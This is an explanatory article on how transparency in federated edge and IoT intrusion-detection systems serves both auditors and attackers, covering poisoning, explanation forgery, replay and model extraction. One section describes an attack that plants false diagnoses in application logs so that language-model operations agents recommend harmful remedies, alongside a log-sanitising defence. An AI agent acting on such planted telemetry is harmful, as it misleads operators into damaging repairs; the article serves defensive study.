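# Transparency in distributed edge and IoT learning systems: how it helps auditors and attackers

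## What does transparency mean in a network of learning devices?

An edge learning system is a machine-learning system that trains or makes decisions on devices and gateways near where the data arise, instead of in one data centre. Examples include phone keyboards that learn to suggest the next word and routers in a sensor network that learn to recognise hostile traffic. Transparency in such a system means that someone receives information about how it works. This information may be the model's parameters, the messages that devices send during training, the reasons behind a decision, measurements of the devices' health, or documentation. Operators and auditors need much of this information to find faults and attacks, but an attacker can use much of the same information to evade, corrupt or copy the system.

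### A fleet of gateways

*DÏoT* (Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector for malware on household devices such as cameras, smart plugs and kettles. These devices rarely have the memory or power to monitor themselves, so the detector runs on the home's gateway, which connects them to the internet. A central service keeps one model for each type of device and combines what the gateways learn. The 2026 survey *Integration of AI in Cybersecurity* still includes the design among federated intrusion detectors.

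Each model is a small neural network trained on the usual order of a device's packets. The gateway turns every packet into a symbol built from seven features, including direction, length and the gap since the previous packet, and the network estimates the probability of that symbol given the previous twenty. A packet with a probability below 0.01 counts as anomalous. If more than half the packets in a window of 250 are anomalous, the gateway raises an alarm. The detector flagged 95.6 per cent of attack windows from Mirai, malware that takes over household devices and uses them in attacks, and it gave no false alarms on a week of traffic from 14 devices in real homes. The trial was small, with 33 devices in the laboratory, only five of which Mirai could infect. When the malware was idle, waiting for commands, detection fell to a third.

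*In-network Attack Detection with Federated Deep Learning in IoT Networks* (Chaudhary, Rajasegarar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent sensor test network with a similar design. It is a radio network of nine Raspberry Pi computers in which three routers jointly train a detector. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, and it flags traffic that it rebuilds badly as suspect.

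### One round of training

Both systems use federated learning, in which devices keep their data and send model updates to a server that combines them into a shared model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard sequence. The server selects devices and sends them the current model. Each gateway trains that model further on the traffic it has recorded at home, then uploads its update, which is the resulting change to the parameters. Some systems upload the retrained parameters instead, which gives the server the same information because it knows the starting parameters. The server then averages the results and the next round begins.

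If gateway $k$ trained on $n_k$ samples and ended with parameters $w_k$, and $n$ is the total number of samples, the new shared model in the household system is

$$w_{\text{new}}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_k \;=\; w_{\text{old}}+\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,(w_k-w_{\text{old}}).$$

For example, three gateways with 100, 300 and 600 samples might start with the same parameter value, 0.40. Local training moves their copies to 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50, so their updates are −0.20, 0 and +0.10. The average weighted by sample count is 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.44. Chaudhary and colleagues weight every router equally, which would give about 0.37 from the same uploads. Knowing the aggregation rule as well as the uploads therefore helps anyone who wants to predict or steer the result.

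The household detector caught only slightly fewer attacks when its training was distributed. It caught 95.60 per cent of attack windows with all the data in one place and 94.07 per cent with the same data split among 15 gateways.

Who can read the uploads depends on how the system collects and combines them. The operator of a plain server can read every gateway's update. In the Raspberry Pi network, a router with others beneath it adds their weights to its own, then passes on the sum and the count. Whoever controls that router can therefore read the parameters of each router that reports to it. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, lets the server see only the sum of the updates.

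### Why honest devices differ

An auditor who could read all three updates in the example would see that one gateway pulls the parameter down while another pulls it up. This is weak evidence of trouble, because honest devices often disagree. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) traces the disagreement to differences in data, hardware and trust.

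Differences in data are the most familiar. One household owns two cameras and a speaker, another a coffee machine used once a day. Their traffic differs in kind, amount and timing, and the longer each gateway trains alone between rounds, the further its copy of the model drifts towards its own household's data. In experiments, researchers often imitate these differences by drawing each device's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α, where a small value such as 0.1 produces very lopsided data. Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring the differences by replacing their 23 models, one per device type, with a single model for all devices. Detection rose slightly, to 97.21 per cent, but false alarms rose from none to 0.67 per cent of windows, or about eight a day in their trial homes.

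Devices also differ in their hardware and connections. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system for Android phones. A phone trains only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network, and the server ignores phones that report too late. Avent and colleagues expect 5 per cent or more of the devices in a round to fail or drop out in systems of this sort. A gateway on a poor line will therefore miss rounds much as a jammed one would. Some designs have devices report their resources. In *CF-HFC* (2026), a scheme for intrusion detection on mixed home and industrial equipment, each device sends a profile of its processor, memory and bandwidth along with its update.

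Networks also differ in how far participants can trust one another. Factories that train a model together can identify one another and sign contracts, but nobody can vet a million homes that way. The household design assumes that attackers have not compromised any gateway, and its authors suggest hardware checks to support this assumption. Much of the literature on attacks does not make it.

These differences compound. The update of −0.20 may come from a household with an unusual camera, a gateway that recorded too little traffic to learn much, or an attacker. Dang and colleagues point out that many robust aggregation rules, which try to limit the influence of odd updates, rely on honest updates being close together. Where data differ sharply, honest devices look like outliers too. The auditor's best argument for seeing more than the average is that nobody can judge an odd update without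 context.

### Five exposure channels

An exposure channel is a route by which information about the system reaches someone. For the gateways there are five that matter.

| Channel | What it contains | Who normally sees it | What an auditor wants from it | What an attacker could want from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Parameters of the detector for each device type | The server's operator; anyone who controls a participating gateway | Proof that the gateways run the approved model; tests against known attacks | A private copy on which to rehearse evasion |
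| Training signals | Single updates, sample counts, the aggregation rule, the list of participants | The server's operator; in a tree, whoever runs a parent router | Traces of a broken or hostile gateway | Clues to a household's data; a pattern that a poisoned update can imitate |
| Explanations | Reasons for single alarms, usually as attributions | Security analysts; sometimes the device's owner | The cause of an alarm; signs that the model leans on an irrelevant feature | The features to change, and in which direction |
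| Telemetry | Traffic logs, load, errors, dropouts, energy use, software versions | The operator's staff and their suppliers | Early warning of faults | A map of the network; a list of weak or outdated devices |
| Documents | Design papers, alarm settings, manufacturers' device descriptions, audit records | Regulators and customers; for published papers, everyone | A history of design choices, changes and tests | Settings that would otherwise take many trials to guess |

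The same telemetry can help both auditors and attackers. In the Raspberry Pi network, each log entry records the sender, the receiver and the time, and entries on routers and end devices also record whether the transfer succeeded. One entry shows a packet travelling from end device E3 through routers R3 and R2 to the coordinator in about half a second. The attack in that experiment redirects a device's messages to a different router, and the changed route would show up in such logs. A few minutes of logs would also show a stranger the layout of the network, including which router carries the most traffic.

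Published documents are an easily overlooked source of transparency. The paper on the household detector gives its alarm settings, a probability of 0.01 and half of a 250-packet window, so a reader can work out that 125 strange packets in a window raise no alarm. This may not help in practice, because the reader still needs to know which packets the model classifies as strange, and an operator can choose other settings.

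Explanations have the most obvious everyday use. If a system stops a conveyor belt, engineers need to know which sensor readings caused the stop before they can repair anything (*Explainable AI in IoT*, 2025). The same survey warns that explanations also bring privacy and security risks.

Calling a system transparent makes little sense without saying to whom. A gateway's owner may hold the full model but never see another household's updates. The server's staff may see every update but no explanations. A regulator may have extensive documentation and nothing else.

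### The attacks, and what attackers know

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Three kinds of attack come up often with edge systems.

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. For example, malware could evade the gateway's detector by spacing out its packets to resemble a camera's ordinary traffic.

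Poisoning means corrupting training data or updates so that the trained model misbehaves. An attacker might stage false traffic for a gateway to learn from, or skip the training and upload invented numbers. Avent and colleagues consider invented updates more powerful because the attacker can construct them for the exact effect desired. The attacker may want to ruin the detector altogether, or to make it fail to detect one thing and otherwise work normally.

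Model extraction means building a working copy of a model from its answers, its explanations or physical access to a device.

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters, while one with black-box access can only send it inputs and see its outputs. Avent and colleagues note that researchers often assume attackers in federated learning have the parameters, because the server broadcasts the model for training. They add an intermediate case, the stale white box, in which the attacker has only a version from an earlier round. The gateway's owner has nearly full white-box access, since the gateway runs the current detector. An attacker whose malware runs on a camera behind that gateway has less than ordinary black-box access, because the camera can send packets but the detector's verdict becomes visible only if the gateway cuts the camera off.

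The term "black box" is too broad. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies that use explanations to attack models, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) distinguish what an attacker knows about a model from what its interface reveals. A service can hide every parameter and still return the gradient with each answer, which is the rate at which the output changes with each input. If the model is linear, one such answer reveals all its weights.

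### What an attribution is

Most explanations in this field are attributions, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to one decision. LIME, a common method, fits a simple model around the case in question and takes the numbers from that model. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows from game theory. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and reveals the feature values one at a time. A feature's contribution is the change in the expected prediction when its value is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features could appear. The contributions and the average prediction add up to the model's actual output.

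For a linear model $f(x)=b+\sum_j w_j x_j$ with independent features, this reduces to

$$\phi_j = w_j\,\bigl(x_j-\mathrm{E}[x_j]\bigr),$$

the feature's weight times the distance of its value from the average. The reason is short, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives the full proof. Revealing feature $j$ replaces its average with its actual value and changes nothing else, so the order makes no difference. If features depend on each other, revealing one also shifts what one should expect of the rest, and the simple formula fails. Network traffic is full of such dependence: a device that sends more packets per second also leaves shorter gaps between them. (Lundberg and Lee print $b$ as the starting value for the linear case. In general the sum comes out right only with the average prediction, $b+\sum_j w_j\mathrm{E}[x_j]$, which is how they define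 the base value elsewhere.)

Suppose a gateway uses a linear score with two roughly independent features: packets per second, with weight 0.02 and average 10, and addresses contacted per minute, with weight 0.5 and average 2. Let $b$ be −1.2, so that the average score is zero. A smart plug suddenly sends 60 packets a second and contacts 12 addresses a minute. Its score is 6, and the attributions are 0.02 × 50 = 1 for the packet rate and 0.5 × 10 = 5 for the addresses. An analyst can see from these that the plug is contacting unusually many addresses, which is how infected devices look for other devices to infect. But anyone who also knows the plug's reading and the average can divide the attribution of 5 by the difference of 10 and recover the weight. This division would not work as simply for the household detector, which is a nonlinear network.

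### The marginal value of a channel

An attacker who used explanations and succeeded might have succeeded without them. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define the leakage from an explanation as a difference:

$$\Delta = M(A \mid o,e,K,Q)\;-\;M(A \mid o,K,Q).$$

$M$ measures the success of attack $A$, and higher values are better for the attacker. The attacker receives the model's outputs $o$, has background knowledge $K$ and may send $Q$ queries. In the first term the attacker also receives the explanations $e$, and everything else stays fixed. If 60 of 100 malware samples get past the gateways with explanations and 52 without, the explanations account for eight points of the attacker's 60% success rate. The review covers the copying of models and the inference of private data but not evasion, although the same subtraction applies there. Replacing $e$ with weights, updates, telemetry or documents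 gives the marginal value of that channel to the attacker.

Many attack papers do not report how much explanations add to an attack's success, usually because they change several things at once. A new attack may combine explanations with a better optimiser, a better way of choosing queries or a larger model for the attacker. Oksuz and colleagues cite an attack that tries to tell whether a given image was in the training data by disturbing the regions an explanation marks as important. It did well, but a version that disturbed regions without using any explanation also beat older methods by a substantial margin, so explanations cannot account for the whole gain. They contrast this with a cleaner experiment on model extraction, which compared predictions alone with predictions plus explanations within one design. There, explanations raised the copied model's accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage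 points on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, and by up to 9.25 on CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs.

Query counts can also be a poor way to compare attackers. A single request for a LIME or SHAP explanation can trigger many evaluations of the model on the server, so two attackers who make the same number of requests may not get the same amount of information. In federated learning, experiments often assume white-box access. If every attacker in an experiment already has the weights, there is no attacker without them for comparison, so the experiment cannot measure the benefit of keeping the weights secret.

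The answer also depends heavily on $K$. Someone who owns a gateway can compute attributions from the model inside it, so publishing them would add little beyond the fleet-wide averages. The same publication might greatly help a malware author who has no gateway. An operator deciding whether to open a channel would want to know how much it would help each of them, and how many more faults an auditor would find with the channel than without it.

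## What do operators learn by looking inside, and can attackers falsify it?

Operators look inside a detector mainly to learn why it fails. A detector may score very well on the network where its developers trained it and badly on another, and operators can't tell why from the scores alone.

### Why detectors fail on new networks

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small detectors, a decision tree and three neural networks, each under 8 kilobytes. They trained them on one set of industrial traffic and ran them, without retraining, on traffic from two other networks. The three traffic recordings came in different formats, so the researchers reduced them to 16 yes-or-no features covering the transport protocol, four packet-header flags, and the class of port at each end. A port is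 a number that directs traffic to a particular program on a machine. Earlier detectors had learned the exact port numbers that happened to appear in one dataset's attacks, so the researchers replaced the numbers with four broad classes: none, well-known, registered and dynamic.

All four detectors reached an F1 score of about 0.97 on traffic from the home network. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of alarms that are real attacks and $R$ is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. With a natural mix of traffic, the scores fell to between 0.18 and 0.28 on a network of 104 IoT devices, and to between 0.09 and 0.13 on an industrial control testbed.

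The researchers then computed SHAP attributions for the two best detectors on 200 test cases. In both, the five highest-ranked features were port classes. These five made up 83 per cent of the total attribution in the tree and 73 per cent in the neural network. The tree's top feature was the absence of a destination port, which occurred in 40.5 per cent of attack traffic in the first dataset but only 0.42 per cent on the IoT network and 0.09 per cent on the control testbed. The tree had learned a peculiarity of the first dataset, so an engineer who saw that ranking before deployment would have had good reason to worry.

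This diagnosis fits the failure on the IoT network better than the one on the control testbed. A detector that treats a missing port as a sign of an attack should miss attacks that have a port, and on the IoT network the tree did miss 43 per cent of attacks. On the control testbed it caught 98 per cent of attacks, but the published scores imply that it also flagged about 99 per cent of the harmless traffic. The testbed recording also lacked the four header flags, which the researchers filled in with zeros, and this may have contributed to the false alarms.

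Removing a suspicious feature does not always fix the problem either. Hakim and colleagues cite a federated study that left out addresses and ports, yet F1 still fell by up to 30 points on unfamiliar networks. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) examines a detector for CICIoT2023, a large recording of attacks on 105 devices. The detector was made with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and one feature, called Number, dominated its built-in importance ranking. The median of Number was 10 in harmless traffic and 100 in attacks. These round values look more like a data preparation setting than malware behavior, though Tolay draws no conclusion. Retraining without Number changed F1 by only about 0.00002, because other features carried the same information.

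An importance ranking therefore gives an auditor a list of features to test by retraining without them. A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a repair, however. When Hakim and colleagues added about 14,800 labelled samples from the IoT network, the tree's F1 score rose from 0.17 to 0.64, but one of the neural networks did not improve with any number of samples they tried.

### Attributions as an alarm

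Attributions can also feed a second detector, which looks for traffic altered to fool the first. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) began with a neural network that separates harmless from malicious traffic in CICIoT2023. They computed the network's SHAP attributions for unaltered malicious samples, 39 numbers per sample, and trained an autoencoder to reconstruct them. The system flags a new sample as altered when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, which they set so that about 1 per cent of clean validation samples exceed it.

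A small change to the input, made to evade detection, may leave each feature looking ordinary but still disturb the pattern of contributions, and the method relies on this disturbance. The gap between packets, for example, ranked 33rd of 39 features in clean samples but second or fourth in altered ones.

The researchers compared their detector with an autoencoder that had the same architecture and used adversarial training, in which a model learns from altered examples. They tried three standard attacks that use the classifier's gradient: FGSM takes one step, PGD takes many small steps, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the classification.

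| Errors per 10,000 samples | Attribution-based detector | Adversarially trained baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Clean samples flagged | 45 | 265 |
| FGSM samples missed | 52 | 1,023 |
| PGD samples missed | 0 | 790 |
| DeepFool samples missed | 96 | 3,351 |

These results are very good against an attacker who does not know about the second detector. The simulated attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, but none of the three attacks also tried to fool the autoencoder. An attacker who knew about both could search for a change that alters the verdict while keeping the attributions close to normal. That search is harder, and an operator would need to know how much harder.

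The paper has other weaknesses. The attacks altered tables of features instead of packets, so some altered samples may not match any traffic that a device could send. The published attributions for FGSM and DeepFool are identical to the last digit for all 39 features, which looks like a copying error. The paper also describes the baseline inconsistently, as trained on FGSM examples in one passage and only on clean data in another.

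Ordinary noise also changes attributions. Tolay made tiny changes to traffic features that did not change the verdict, then compared the five features with the largest attributions before and after. All five typically stayed the same in a random forest, another method that combines many trees, but typically only four did in the XGBoost detector. An alarm based on attributions has to tolerate this much change, and an attacker could avoid detection by staying within that tolerance.

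### What explanations cost on small devices

Sharma and colleagues recommend their method for devices with few resources but ran it on a Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Measurements on such devices are scarce. *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning* (Taguta, Nturambirwe and Nyirenda, 2026) reports some from an apple cold store in South Africa. A Raspberry Pi 4 predicted the room's temperature every five minutes and computed SHAP attributions only when the prediction fell outside the safe range.

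An explanation took about 195 milliseconds, slightly less than the 228 milliseconds for the prediction. Average processor use rose from 1.89 to 2.42 per cent, a relative increase of 28 per cent on a machine that was nearly idle. The researchers sampled memory before the explanation ran, so its memory use is unknown. They measured energy only for the whole installation, which drew about 8 watts, or 0.7 watt-hours per prediction. At 8 watts, 195 milliseconds of work would use roughly 1.6 joules, less than a thousandth of the energy used per prediction. This rough estimate suggests that occasional explanations add very little to the energy use of a mains-powered gateway. It does not apply to a battery-powered sensor with a microcontroller.

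The choice of model can affect explanation time more than the choice of device. On a PC, Tolay computed exact SHAP values for 5,000 decisions by three detectors with nearly equal F1 scores. This took 1.5 seconds for the XGBoost detector, 5.6 seconds for a single decision tree and 701 seconds for the random forest. Each detector made the 5,000 decisions themselves in 0.03 seconds or less. An operator who picked the random forest for its low rate of false alarms would find its decisions very slow to explain.

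Explaining only the alarms, as the cold-store system does, reduces the work but leaves out missed attacks, which an auditor most wants to understand. In Tolay's test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless samples, it halved the work compared with explaining every verdict. To include missed attacks, Tolay also explained samples judged harmless but with a slightly raised attack probability. Covering about 95 per cent of missed attacks this way reduced the work by only 15 to 23 per cent, and by 2 to 3 per cent when attacks dominated the traffic.

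Few studies report the overhead of explanations. Tolay compared five earlier papers on explainable intrusion detection and found that only one had measured it. *Next-Gen Explainable AI (XAI) for Federated and Distributed Internet of Things Systems* (Karras, Giannaros and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a wider literature and found that researchers often apply computationally heavy explanation methods to constrained devices without accounting for delay, memory or energy. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026) targets the Cortex-M7 microcontroller but reports runtimes from its experimental environment, with a warning that they should not be taken as delays on that chip.

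### Finding devices that flip labels

Explanations can also help a server decide which devices to trust. In a label-flipping attack, a malicious device trains on deliberately mislabeled data, such as infected traffic marked as harmless. *Edge-Based Detection of Label Flipping Attacks in Federated Learning Using Explainable AI* (2025) uses Grad-CAM to look for such devices. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the image regions that most raised a class's score. The system makes heatmaps for each device and each class, then clusters them by similarity to expose outliers.

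Examining one class at a time makes sense because a device that swaps only the labels for 3 and 8 may behave normally on every other digit. The paper reports accurate detection even when malicious devices made up a substantial part of the network. Its tests used MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The images in both are small and centred, so honest devices probably produce similar heatmaps. Heatmaps from gateways that monitor different household gadgets would be much less alike.

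*AntiFLipper* (2025) needs far less information. Each device runs the shared model on its own data and reports the accuracy. The server estimates the accuracy to expect from the device's mix of labels and treats the device as suspect if it reports a lower figure, because correct predictions count as errors when the labels have been flipped. In a test on photographs with 40 per cent of devices flipping all their labels, the method identified every attacker and flagged no honest device. The final model reached 72.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.2 per cent for the best rival defence.

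The method's weakness is that the suspected device supplies the evidence. A device that flipped its labels and then reported a false but plausible accuracy would remove the signal the method depends on.

### Poisoned heatmaps

Malicious devices can also change what an auditor sees in the shared model. Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, describe an attack on federated image classifiers that leaves nearly all predictions alone and shifts the heatmaps. In each round, a malicious device does the following:

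1. It receives the shared model and computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for each of its own training images.
2. It tries a range of colour changes on each image, such as a shift in hue, stronger or weaker colour channels, or different brightness and contrast.
3. It discards every version that the model classifies differently from the original.
4. From the remaining versions, it keeps the one with the heatmap least like the original's.
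5. It trains on the recoloured images with their correct labels and sends its update to the server.

Because the labels are correct, the model still learns to classify well from the poisoned updates. Over successive rounds, it also learns to rely on different parts of the image. The attacker can recolour images quite visibly because the server never receives them.

The researchers measured the damage as peak overlap, the share of the most highlighted pixels that the clean and poisoned models have in common. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

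| Malicious devices | Peak overlap after 20 rounds | Peak overlap after 50 rounds | Predictions unchanged after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.4% | 66.3% | 98.7% |
| 30% | 58.1% | 41.2% | 98.1% |
| 50% | 50.7% | 35.5% | 98.6% |

The paper's summary misstates these results in two ways. It reports that overlap falls *by* up to 35 per cent, but overlap falls *to* about 35 per cent, which is a much larger loss. It also calls the last column accuracy, though the column measures agreement between predictions. The attack-free model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 70.2 per cent.

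The results also don't compare two honest training runs, which would produce somewhat different heatmaps. With no malicious devices, the reported overlap is exactly 100 per cent, which suggests that the researchers compared the clean model with itself. The drop from 100 to 66 per cent may therefore partly reflect ordinary variation between runs. The further decline as the share of malicious devices grows is better evidence of the attack's effect.

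Robust aggregation rules helped only partly. In one comparison, overlap was 41 per cent with plain averaging and 58 to 59 per cent with three robust rules. These rules screen for updates of unusual size or direction, and the poisoned updates look fairly ordinary.

Grad-CAM still worked in these experiments, and its heatmaps reflected a real change in the model. An auditor who saw heatmaps centred on the background might reject a model that predicts well, or might stop paying attention to heatmaps, and either would help a saboteur. Making a harmful model look harmless would be a more serious deception, but these experiments did not test it.

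*Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) describes a more direct forgery. Devices in its design send summaries of their explanations to a server, which combines them into a shared reference. A malicious device sends a summary that exaggerates one chosen group of features, regardless of its data, and keeps its training loss within normal limits to avoid simple filters.

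A minority of malicious gateways might be enough to mislead operators about why a detector raises alarms. Suppose, as a toy example, that honest gateways attribute 50 per cent of their alarms to the number of addresses contacted and 10 per cent to packet size, while malicious ones report 100 per cent for packet size. If the server averages the reports, three malicious gateways in ten are enough to rank packet size first, with 37 per cent against 35 for addresses contacted. The detector would be unchanged, but an engineer would start by investigating the wrong feature.

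### Telemetry that outsiders write

An attacker usually needs control of a device to forge explanations, but may need much less access to forge telemetry, because systems copy text from outsiders into their logs. For example, a failed login record often contains whatever the visitor typed as a username.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, used this weakness against operations agents, which are language models that read telemetry, diagnose faults and recommend or make repairs. Their attacker, who can reach only the public side of an application, sends requests that fail and that contain a false diagnosis with a harmful remedy. The application copies this text into its records, the burst of errors sets off an alert, and the agent reads the records to find the cause. In one example, the planted text blamed an outdated web server and recommended an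 upgrade from a software source the attacker chose. The agent adopted the diagnosis and added the server's real version number, which made the advice more convincing to anyone who reviewed it.

The researchers tested two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), three applications and three harmful remedies, with five trials of each combination. The agent recommended the attacker's remedy in 90 per cent of the 180 trials. The rate fell to 82 per cent for a hotel-booking application, partly because outsiders could write only into recorded web addresses, which garbled the text. Ordinary prompt injection, which uses an explicit instruction to make a model abandon its task, never worked in the same setting, and the agent often identified it as an attack. A false diagnosis succeeded because it resembled the information the agent was looking for.

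Both models are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4.1 was already fooled less often than GPT-4o (84 per cent against 96), so the 90 per cent figure may not hold for current agents. The applications were cloud services rather than networks of small devices, but a home gateway's logs also contain text from outside, such as the name a new device announces when it joins the network.

Pasquini and colleagues also propose a defence well suited to telemetry. Most log entries follow fixed templates, so software can identify in advance which parts an outsider could fill in and remove them before the agent reads the entry. In their tests, this blocked the attacks without making the agent worse at its job, because diagnosing a fault rarely depends on what a visitor typed.

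### Old readings

Telemetry can mislead even when every value was once true. A compromised gateway could record an hour of normal measurements and resend them during an attack, which is called replay. Signing each message does not prevent this by itself, because an old message keeps its valid signature. The auditor can send a fresh random number and require the gateway to include it in the signed reply. This proves that the gateway created the reply after the request, but it could still have included old measurements.

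Data can also go stale without an attack, which makes replay harder to spot. In the cold store, two sensors reported every five minutes on separate clocks, and the software combined each vibration reading with the latest temperature and humidity it had. The system also had five long interruptions, caused by problems such as flat batteries, power cuts and lost connections. Over 24 days, it made no predictions for 79 hours. An auditor who treated every gap or old value as an attack would have raised many false alarms. Taguta and colleagues studied these natural failures but did not test replay.

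### Reading a report from a suspect device

An auditor can start by asking who produced each part of a report. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes automated investigation of intruders who touch decoy resources in a cloud service. It separates log fields that the provider generates from those that a client supplies, and links events using only the provider's fields.

The same division applies to the gateways. The server can observe directly when a message arrived and what update it contained. It can also run the shared model on its own test data and compute the attributions there, so no device needs to supply them. Riya and colleagues suggest such a check, which would compare heatmaps for the same held-out images from round to round. It could reveal that the shared model has changed but not which device changed it. For other facts, including the gateway's local data, local accuracy and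 processor load, the server must rely on what the gateway reports.

How much that word is worth depends on how differently honest and compromised gateways would report. If $C$ means that the gateway is compromised, $H$ that it is honest, and $r$ is the report, then

$$\frac{P(C\mid r)}{P(H\mid r)}=\frac{P(r\mid C)}{P(r\mid H)}\times\frac{P(C)}{P(H)}.$$

Suppose 5 per cent of gateways are compromised and honest ones report good health 99 per cent of the time. Malware that can write the gateway's reports will report good health just as often. The first ratio on the right is then 1, and after a healthy report the auditor should still put the chance of compromise at 5 per cent. If the malware hides only half of its bad readings, a healthy report lowers the chance to about 2.6 per cent.

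Comparing a gateway's record with someone else's can be far more informative. Suppose traffic counts at the gateway and the next router differ for 40 per cent of compromised gateways and, because of lost packets, for 2 per cent of uncompromised ones. A mismatch then raises the chance of compromise from 5 to about 51 per cent, which justifies an inspection but not expelling a household from the network.

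This works only if the attacker cannot alter the second record. In the Raspberry Pi network, a compromised router could edit the logs of the devices beneath it to match its own if those logs pass through it unsigned. The auditor would then do better to compare the router's log with the one kept by the router above it.

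## How do attackers obtain the shared model, and what does a copy let them do?

Sharma and colleagues' experiments gave the simulated attacker the detector's parameters. This is realistic for a federated fleet, where anyone who controls a participating device can read them. An attacker without such a device can try to extract the model from an app or firmware, infer it from measurements of the chip that runs it, or train a copy on its outputs, but these methods are harder.

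### Joining the fleet

The server sends participants the model for training, so a malicious participant can inspect its parameters, as Avent and colleagues pointed out in 2019. In *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning*, Abad, Picek and colleagues (2022) list what else a participant knows, including the model's architecture and the local training settings. They conclude that most attacks on federated learning are white-box. An outsider can at best intercept messages or query the finished model.

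An attacker can get white-box access to the household detector for about the price of a gateway. An attacker who wants the camera model may also need to plug in a camera, because the service keeps a separate model for each device type. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because the devices still have to receive the combined model in a form they can run.

Vetting might keep attackers out of a federation of organisations, which usually has 2 to 100 members according to Abad and colleagues. But a federation of phones or IoT devices may have up to ten billion members.

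### Reading the model from an app or firmware

Many devices run a model they don't help train, and it comes as part of their software. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. Of these, 41 per cent stored their models without encryption, so anyone could copy the models from the apps' installation packages.

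The researchers identified encrypted files by their entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look. Encrypted models came very close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte, while unencrypted ones typically measured between 3.5 and 7.5. An ordinary app can't compute with an encrypted model, so it has to decrypt the model before using it. The researchers therefore ran apps with encrypted models and searched the phone's memory for decrypted copies. This simple attack recovered models from 66 per cent of the apps they tried it on.

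Sun, Sun and colleagues also contacted 12 major vendors, including Google and Facebook. Five responded, and two of those were aware of the impact but had no good solution.

Later work suggests that encryption at least slows attackers down. *THEMIS* (2025) tested an earlier memory-extraction method on several real apps, and the method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a study that covered more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Advanced methods that worked in a test setup often failed on real apps there. But the review also describes DeMistify, a tool that generates scripts to reuse an app's model, which worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps.

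In the newest measurement, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple system images and devices. These models are part of the operating system and do jobs such as filtering text messages and predicting battery charging. The researchers found readable parameters in 368 of the files. The other files are not necessarily safer, because they recognised no encryption in any of the weight formats they found. They also converted 155 compiled models, which standard desktop tools could not open, into a form those tools could run.

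The count includes copies of the same model on different systems, so it overstates the number of distinct models. The test for readable parameters was also lenient, because it accepted any file sample that looked like ordinary decimal numbers, even if every number was the same. A stricter test would reduce the number of readable weight files from 281 to 238.

Apple publishes its system images, so an attacker can get many of these models without buying a phone. Some settings come with the models. On a test device, the researchers found that the filter for US English marks a message as promotional only if its score reaches 0.85. An attacker with the model and that threshold can see how far a message's score is from the cutoff.

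### Measuring the chip

If the software is protected against access, an attacker who has the device can try side-channel analysis, which infers secrets from the physical effects of a computation. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) lists power consumption, electromagnetic emissions, timing, light and sound as possible sources of this information, and traces the method to attacks on smartcards in the 1990s.

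The method works because a chip's power draw depends slightly on the numbers it is processing. Suppose a chip multiplies known inputs by a secret 8-bit weight, which has 256 possible values. For each possible value, the attacker predicts how the power draw should vary across the inputs and compares that prediction with measurements. The correct value should give the best match. Recovering 1,000 weights one at a time takes at most 256,000 comparisons, whereas trying every combination would be impossible.

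*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) used electromagnetic emissions to recover the architecture of models on Google's Edge TPU, a chip that speeds up neural networks on small devices. The attack recovered each layer's type and settings, such as the number and size of its filters, but not the weights.

Their attack identifies one layer at a time:

1. It records the chip's emissions while the unknown model runs.
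2. It runs about 5,500 possible versions of the first layer on the same board and records each one.
3. It keeps the version with the recording most similar to the unknown model's.
4. It fixes that layer and repeats the search for the next one.

Working through the layers in order takes about 11,000 trials for two layers, while testing every possible pair would take more than 30 million. Each layer still takes about three hours, so a 28-layer model takes three and a half days, and the largest model tested, with 242 layers, would take a month.

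The researchers removed the board's cooling fan and heat sink and used a probe on a motorised table, a high-end oscilloscope and equipment to align the recordings. The attacker must also be able to load other models onto the device. Such an attack is far beyond the means of a casual thief, but a competitor or a well-funded criminal group could afford it.

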